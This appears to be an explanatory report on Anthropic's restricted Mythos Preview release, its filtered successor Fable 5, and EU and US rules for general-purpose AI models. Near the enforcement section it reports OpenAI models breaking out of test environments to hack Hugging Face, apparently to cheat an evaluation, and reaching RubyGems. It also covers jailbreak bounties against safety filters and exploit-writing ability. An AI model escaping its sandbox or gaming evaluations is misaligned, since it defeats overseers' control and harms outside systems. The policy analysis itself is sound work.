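Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with a program for sharing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside organizations that joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June, about 150 organizations had the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

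In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws before then. Restricting the model resembles staged release, but OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 over hypothetical harms, whereas Anthropic had seen what its model did to real software. Paulo Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision a departure from how companies had released their leading closed models.

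Anthropic notes in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its safety policy did not require the restriction. It also judged that the risk of new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The main reason was the model's hacking ability, specifically its ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner doesn't allow. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as a primary motive for the limited release.

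### Where the ability came from

If Anthropic had trained the model specifically to hack, it might have released a version without that training. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that they did not explicitly train it for this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to fix it knows most of what is needed to exploit it, and a model that can run a program, look at the result and try again can both fix flaws and exploit them. Only Anthropic can check the claim because its training data are private, but it gives the same explanation for the hacking skills of two later models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

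The speed of the change seems to have surprised Anthropic. In March its researchers had written that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce hacking skill separately from a model's other abilities. It experimented with this while training Opus 4.7, which it released a week after the Glasswing announcement. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also weaker in general, so it is unclear from the comparison how well the experiment worked. Opus 5, released in July, is a better test. SecurityWeek reported that it came close to the most capable Claude model at spotting flaws but stayed well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic attributed this partly to not having trained Opus 5 on offensive tasks. But it says much the same of Mythos Preview,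 and Opus 5 is also a cheaper model, so something else may explain the gap. Finding flaws looks hard to separate from reading code well. The makers of Evo 2 could leave dangerous viruses out of its training data, but leaving out everything that teaches a model to find software flaws would mean leaving out most of the programming data.

### How large the jump was

In one test, Anthropic had its models write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. That figure somewhat overstates Mythos Preview's ability, because almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws and the test left out several of the browser's defenses. But Mythos Preview still did much better than older models when the researchers removed those two flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security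 training also got working exploits by leaving the model to run overnight, so users needed less skill than before.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model was a step up in cyber capabilities, which were already improving fast across models. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports from the same tests that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

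The most careful outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The skeptics who had seen little difference between the two models had relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both scored near the maximum.

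Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and an older model with a large enough budget might have produced a similar rise. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models had already been good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious.

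The evidence for the danger is therefore stronger than the evidence that defenders needed this particular model. A criminal needs a working exploit, but a software company mostly needs to know where the flaws are, and it might have found many of them with a public model and a share of the $100 million. Fewer false alarms do save maintainers time, which matters when their time limits how quickly flaws get fixed. At the time of the announcement, they had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

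Some critics dismissed the announcement as marketing. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50, although he had made an alarmed video about it himself. Anthropic had tried to address the complaint about evaluation in advance by giving the model to outside testers. For flaws it could not yet describe, it published a digital fingerprint of each report, so anyone can later confirm that the report existed in April. The fingerprinted reports can prove the flaws were real, but they can't show how much human help the model had. Epoch's view that the abilities "aren't just hype" seems right for exploits.

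### What the restriction cost

Glasswing's terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. A bank in the program could have it search the bank's software for flaws but not analyze loans, and a cancer researcher could not use it at all. Anthropic's own staff had been using it for everyday work since February 24. In a company survey, its technical staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with it as with no AI, although Anthropic thinks the effect on overall research progress was much smaller. For nine weeks, then, Anthropic had the model's general benefits, partners had only the cybersecurity benefits, and everyone else had to wait. The price would have kept many people away even without these restrictions, since partners who had used up their free credits were to pay more than twice what Fable 5 later cost.

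A company that decides who may use such a model also decides whose software gets fixed first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a program that limits the model to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic argues that these companies' products make up a very large part of what attackers can reach, so a hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. This is a fair point about shared software, but such fixes don't help a hospital whose records run on a program from a small supplier outside the project, or one that takes a year to install updates. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but in April it chose the partners itself.

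### How long the head start lasted

As with GPT-2, withholding the model helped only until rivals caught up, and Epoch's estimate indicates roughly how long that would take. If progress merely continued at its earlier rate, a model seven months ahead of trend in April would be ordinary by about November 2026. The margin of error puts the date between July 2026 and May 2027.

By June, no rival in Epoch's comparison had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 came closest, and OpenAI had released it to the public while also paying for defensive work through its Daybreak program. No catastrophe followed, but because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploits, this is weak evidence for some people's conclusion that Anthropic had been too cautious. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that other leading companies also announced models capable of hacking on their own.

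Restricting Mythos Preview may never have provided a head start in finding software flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but nobody can withhold those models now. In July, Anthropic gave ordinary customers nearly all of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws through Opus 5, with filters against exploit writing.

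A few months can be enough for a browser maker to protect its users, because it sends them fixes automatically. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did with earlier automated tools for finding flaws, but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if developers release models carelessly.

### Fable 5: restricting requests instead of users

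On June 9 Anthropic released a successor as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters, and Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the hacking filters lifted.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Organizations Anthropic selected | The general public | Glasswing partners |
| Permitted work | Defensive cybersecurity | Almost any lawful use | Defensive cybersecurity |
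| Hacking requests | Monitored but not blocked | Sent to a weaker model | Allowed |

As with biology questions, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the hacking requests that Fable 5's filters catch, and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the reasoning is that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the dangerous requests. The filters treat distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, the same way. This arrangement removes most of the drawbacks of April's restriction. Stripe, a payments company, reported that in one day Fable 5 made a change throughout 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

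In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was too dangerous. Nine weeks later, it publicly released a successor, Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was largely due to the company's greater confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. The two decisions are consistent if the filters hold, since only the filters account for the different outcomes.

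It is harder to establish whether the filters hold. Outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, but the UK institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic described breaking the filters as extremely difficult but not impossible. It began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, so it could detect attacks that got through.

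*Behold Mythos!* from DeepLearning.AI reports that Fable 5 was designed to give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, a restriction unrelated to hacking or biology. Researchers complained that these hidden limits sabotaged their work, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). Without a notice, users may unknowingly rely on a poor answer instead of looking elsewhere.

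### The government's order

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind on AI models.

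The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Opus 4.8 answers Fable 5's blocked requests, so even a perfect filter would have protected little in this case. Anthropic still trained a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

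The order had the same drawback as April's restriction, but it affected far more people. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people lost a model because of a doubt about one ability, though most of them used it for something else. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so under a law with a clear and fair process. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The order fits Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention fairly well, because it was a response to an anticipated harm and restricted users who had done nothing wrong.

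Access returned on July 1. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and proposed that developers rate jailbreaks on a common scale. One criterion would be how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would have scored very low.

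### Looser filters and wider access

Overcautious filters also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. In September Anthropic loosened the filters, which could reduce hacking-related interruptions per session by roughly 60 percent for some users. It again released its next model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for approved users.

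In October Anthropic expanded its verification program for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

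## The EU AI Act: making generality a legal category

When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the European Union already had a law that covered such decisions, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, inspect AI models, tell developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the regulatory concept of general-purpose AI to this act. The Commission's first draft regulated uses of AI. Lawmakers added the rules on general models later, because a system with thousands of possible uses didn't fit a law that classified systems by their intended use.

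### Classifying systems by use

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, sorting AI systems into levels of risk by what they were for. The final law keeps this structure, as the Commission's *AI Act* page describes. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their general behavior. Other uses are high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Makers of high-risk systems have to test and document them and make sure people can oversee them. Makers of chatbots mostly have to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, and the law adds no new duties for most other AI systems.

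These levels suited narrow AI. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows what the program is for and can test it on old applications, and an inspector can check whether it treats men and women equally. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all help to make decisions about people. They therefore raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can cover them.

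The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything that involved text, so regulators had no single intended use to classify. Under the proposal, a company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

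### Who should carry the duties

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, tried two opposite solutions. In November 2021 a draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, largely exempted general-purpose systems and placed the duties on whoever gave such a system a regulated use. In May 2022 France, as the new chair, proposed that developers of these systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers could use the systems for high-risk purposes.

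The governments agreed on a version of the French proposal in December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A developer could still avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users would nearly always have such a reason.

The largest developers wanted the strictest duties to fall on deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to a particular use. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine published the following June, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use its abilities in high-risk ways. *Time* reported that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for deployers to bear the main responsibility. Their argument had merit because only the deployer knows whether a model is ranking job applicants or writing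 birthday cards, but a small deployer can't inspect the model's training or repair a flaw in it.

In June 2023, the European Parliament wanted developers of foundation models, another name for base models, to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before release, whatever their customers planned to do. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Two young companies that built base models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, feared that strict rules would hold them back.

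The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model would have some duties, mainly to provide information, and developers of the most powerful models would also have safety duties. A code of practice would supply the details. The rules on high-risk uses remained, so a recruitment tool built on a chatbot model would come under both sets of rules.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

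Article 3(63) of the Act, as quoted by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The definition depends on the range of tasks each model can do, so a method of image recognition used in a hundred industries would not qualify if each trained model did only one job. It applies however a model is released, whether as open weights or through a developer's website.

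Critics found the definition vague because it does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission therefore published guidelines in July 2025 with a numerical indicator. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A very large model above this threshold could still fail to qualify if it only transcribes speech, and a smaller model below it could qualify if it is general enough.

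The training-compute indicator is easy to apply, but it measures the developer's effort, while Brundage's definition of generality depends on the user's effort. Two models trained with the same compute could require very different amounts of effort from users if one follows plain instructions and the other needs fine-tuning for each job.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The act's stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The legal definition, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers risks that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The harms could include serious damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for generality.

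A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Above the indicator for generality |
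| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the line for systemic risk |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the line for systemic risk |

The first row is GPT-3, and the other two are close to versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. It can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the stricter duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced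 models.

The estimate shows some weaknesses of a compute threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to work through a user's problem, even though using more of it can make the answers much better.

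A fixed threshold also covers more developers as training gets cheaper, which Bernardi and colleagues had warned about. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as under review. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP as of July 27, 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

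The argument for a higher threshold follows from the law's definition of systemic risk, which depends on a model being among the most advanced of its time. An older model could therefore drop out of the category as others overtake it. This makes sense for dangers that society has learned to handle, and the European Commission mentions such adaptation in a question-and-answer document as a reason the list may change. But a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer because a better model exists. If the Commission raises the threshold, it could still designate models below it, though it would have to examine each one.

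### Duties at each level

The duties depend on the model's level of risk and on whether its developer publishes it under a free and open-source license.

| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Other models without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical records for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
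| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by attacking its safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

The documents a model's provider gives other companies must explain the model's abilities and limits in enough detail for those companies to meet their own legal duties. A maker of recruitment software, for example, needs to know how the model was tested before it can judge whether its own product is fair.

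The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

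### The 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU amended the act with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The package made no marked changes to Article 51 or to the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* text.

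The rules therefore take effect in almost the reverse of the order in which officials wrote them. In December 2026 the developer of a base model already has duties under the act, but the maker of a recruitment tool built on that model has another year before the high-risk rules apply. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, apply to the tool in the meantime.

The package also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about nine years after face-swapped pornography spread on Reddit. Lawmakers can write a very clear ban on a particular use, but only once they know about that use.

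### Whether the model is the right thing to regulate

Wang and colleagues think the generality of a model makes it a poor target for regulation, and they call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the contracts may contain invented facts or reveal clients' secrets, and the code may have security flaws. A rule that covers all three uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. It can then rely only on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but are weak indicators of the likely harm.

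Wang and colleagues argue that a general model is hard to evaluate. A test of a hiring program has a clear target, covers a known range of inputs, and gives similar results when someone else repeats it. A general model has no single task to test, so evaluators give it standard questions that often have little in common with the work people use it for. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because one company may train the model, a second fine-tune it, and a third sell the product. They recommend that regulators focus on uses and their effects, rely only sparingly on technical measures such as compute, and look for other points where they can prevent harm.

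The main reason to regulate the model as well is that its developer can fix problems that nobody else can. During the negotiations, Maham and Küspert warned in *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023) that a flaw in one model could spread to thousands of products. If a model sometimes reveals private details from its training data, each company that builds on it could add a filter, but some would do this badly or not at all. The developer could retrain the model or filter its output once for everyone. Schwab and colleagues add that what a model can do may not be apparent from any single application. Their example is sexual images of children. The developer's training data and safety work determine whether a model can produce them, but the images may turn up anywhere.

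Deployers' duties also do little to stop criminals. Regulators can find and penalize an employer that breaks the rules on recruitment software, but a person using a model to break into a hospital network will ignore those duties. Police can pursue that person afterwards and the hospital can improve its defenses, but before the attack the developer may be the only party in the AI supply chain that both obeys regulators and can refuse the request.

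Evaluation is also easier for the dangers that the EU's safety chapter names. Nobody can test whether a model is safe for every purpose, but Anthropic could count how often Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for Firefox. Such tests can still miss abilities, but they have a clear target and other people can repeat them.

Wang and colleagues' case is strongest for harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring. The developer of a base model can't tell in advance how an employer will word its instructions or what it will do with the answers. The EU largely accepts this by regulating both models and their uses, so delaying the use rules leaves a real gap.

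The rules for fine-tuning leave another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train the whole 70-billion-parameter model. The rule sensibly exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, but it also exempts someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals, which takes very little compute. The original developer has to consider that danger before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

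### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only encourage developers to comply. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

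The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's IAPP article *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies had to explain how they followed copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company.

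The AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect. Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If tens of models pass the threshold, that is perhaps one or two people per model. The office can make developers do much of the testing, but it needs its own experts to recognize a weak test.

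The AI Act's first hard case began in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic and later Google reported that their models had also gained access to other companies' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

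It is uncertain whether the act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties to reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told her that the act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts a product on the market, and that its powers over unreleased models raise complex questions.

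Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it sells. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might therefore qualify, but one that exists only in a test environment probably would not. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A law that applies from the point of sale suits most products because they rarely cause harm before then, but an AI agent with internet access can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

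Soares also reports that in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident under the act but did not. This failure is simpler than the disputed ones, and an office with 36 evaluators may depend heavily on companies to report such incidents themselves.

### Laws in US states and other countries

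American states have set higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table would reach that level only if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. California also imposes its most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

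New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to the trade publication The Paypers. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

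A revenue test protects start-ups and university laboratories from paperwork they can't afford. It also exempts a small company with a very capable model from the strictest duties, though that model could do as much harm as one from a large company. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so its rules depend more on the model itself, but they also cover smaller developers.

Most other governments have written few binding rules for base models. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no leading developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's capabilities. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

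One practical reason for this is that a country can more easily regulate a local bank that uses a model than a company in California that trained it. Some governments may hope to benefit from the EU's rules instead, but Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether they will. A developer can give European customers extra documents while selling the same model elsewhere without them, so the EU's information duties may do little for anyone else. If the EU requires a safer model, customers everywhere might get it, because making a separate version for Europe would be expensive. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can more cheaply switch on additional filters for European users alone.

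## A 2019 model of cooperation between AI companies

Even where laws on AI safety apply, companies still have a lot of choice about how long to test a model and when to release it. A company that is more careful than the law requires may lose customers to one that isn't. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, worked out when a company would choose to be careful anyway. Their model is simple enough to test Brundage's claim that generality makes such problems worse.

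### Why companies may spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries invest in safety because customers prefer safe products, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that all these incentives are weaker for AI.

Customers can't judge the safety of a neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect the plane's software. Waiting to see which systems fail doesn't help customers if the first failure is catastrophic. Askell and colleagues expect catastrophic failures to become more likely as AI becomes more general, because people will rely on it in more fields.

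Liability works poorly when the victims aren't the customers or the harm has no clear source. A court may buy a biased program for predicting reoffending, but the defendants suffer from its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. If machine-written text slowly destroys trust in what people read online, no single company is clearly responsible. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

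In 2019 few laws dealt specifically with AI, and Askell and colleagues doubted that regulators would understand the technology well enough or act quickly enough. The EU and several American states have since passed such laws, but expertise is still scarce. For example, the EU's team has only 36 evaluators.

### How a race lowers safety further

When several AI companies are almost level, one that spends an extra month on testing may lose the lead. If it skips the testing, its rivals have a reason to skip theirs. The companies may all end up in the same order as if they had been careful, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulation and lawsuits limit how much safety work they can skip.

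Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* why close races are the most dangerous. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus *s* is highest builds the first AI, which has probability *s* of avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

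Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level:

s = Δ / e (or 1, if the lead is larger than e)

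With an enmity of 0.5, a leader who is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and abilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows its own ability or the other's, and two thirds if both teams know both abilities. With five teams, the chances are four fifths and five sixths.

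These results depend on a large reward for being first. Askell and colleagues concede that companies often do better by entering a market later, when they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore say they are analyzing more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### When cooperation pays

In the 2019 model, a company cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else. They would have to be careful about antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from cooperating against their customers, for example by fixing prices.

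Each company's payoff depends on what both companies do:

| | The other company cooperates | The other company defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **This company defects** | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in this company's view, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating pays when its expected value is higher than that of defecting:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

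Collecting the terms gives a more revealing form:

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

Here *a* − *c* is what a company gains by being careful when its rival is careful too, and *d* − *b* is what it loses by being careful alone. If both are positive, the company cooperates when *p* is above (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). Some invented payoffs show how much this threshold can vary.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed for cooperation |
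|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | *p* above 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | *p* above 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | No level is enough |

The top row is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if the other seems unreliable. In the middle row, mutual defection is so bad that a company has little to lose by trying to cooperate, so it needs only half as much trust as in the top row.

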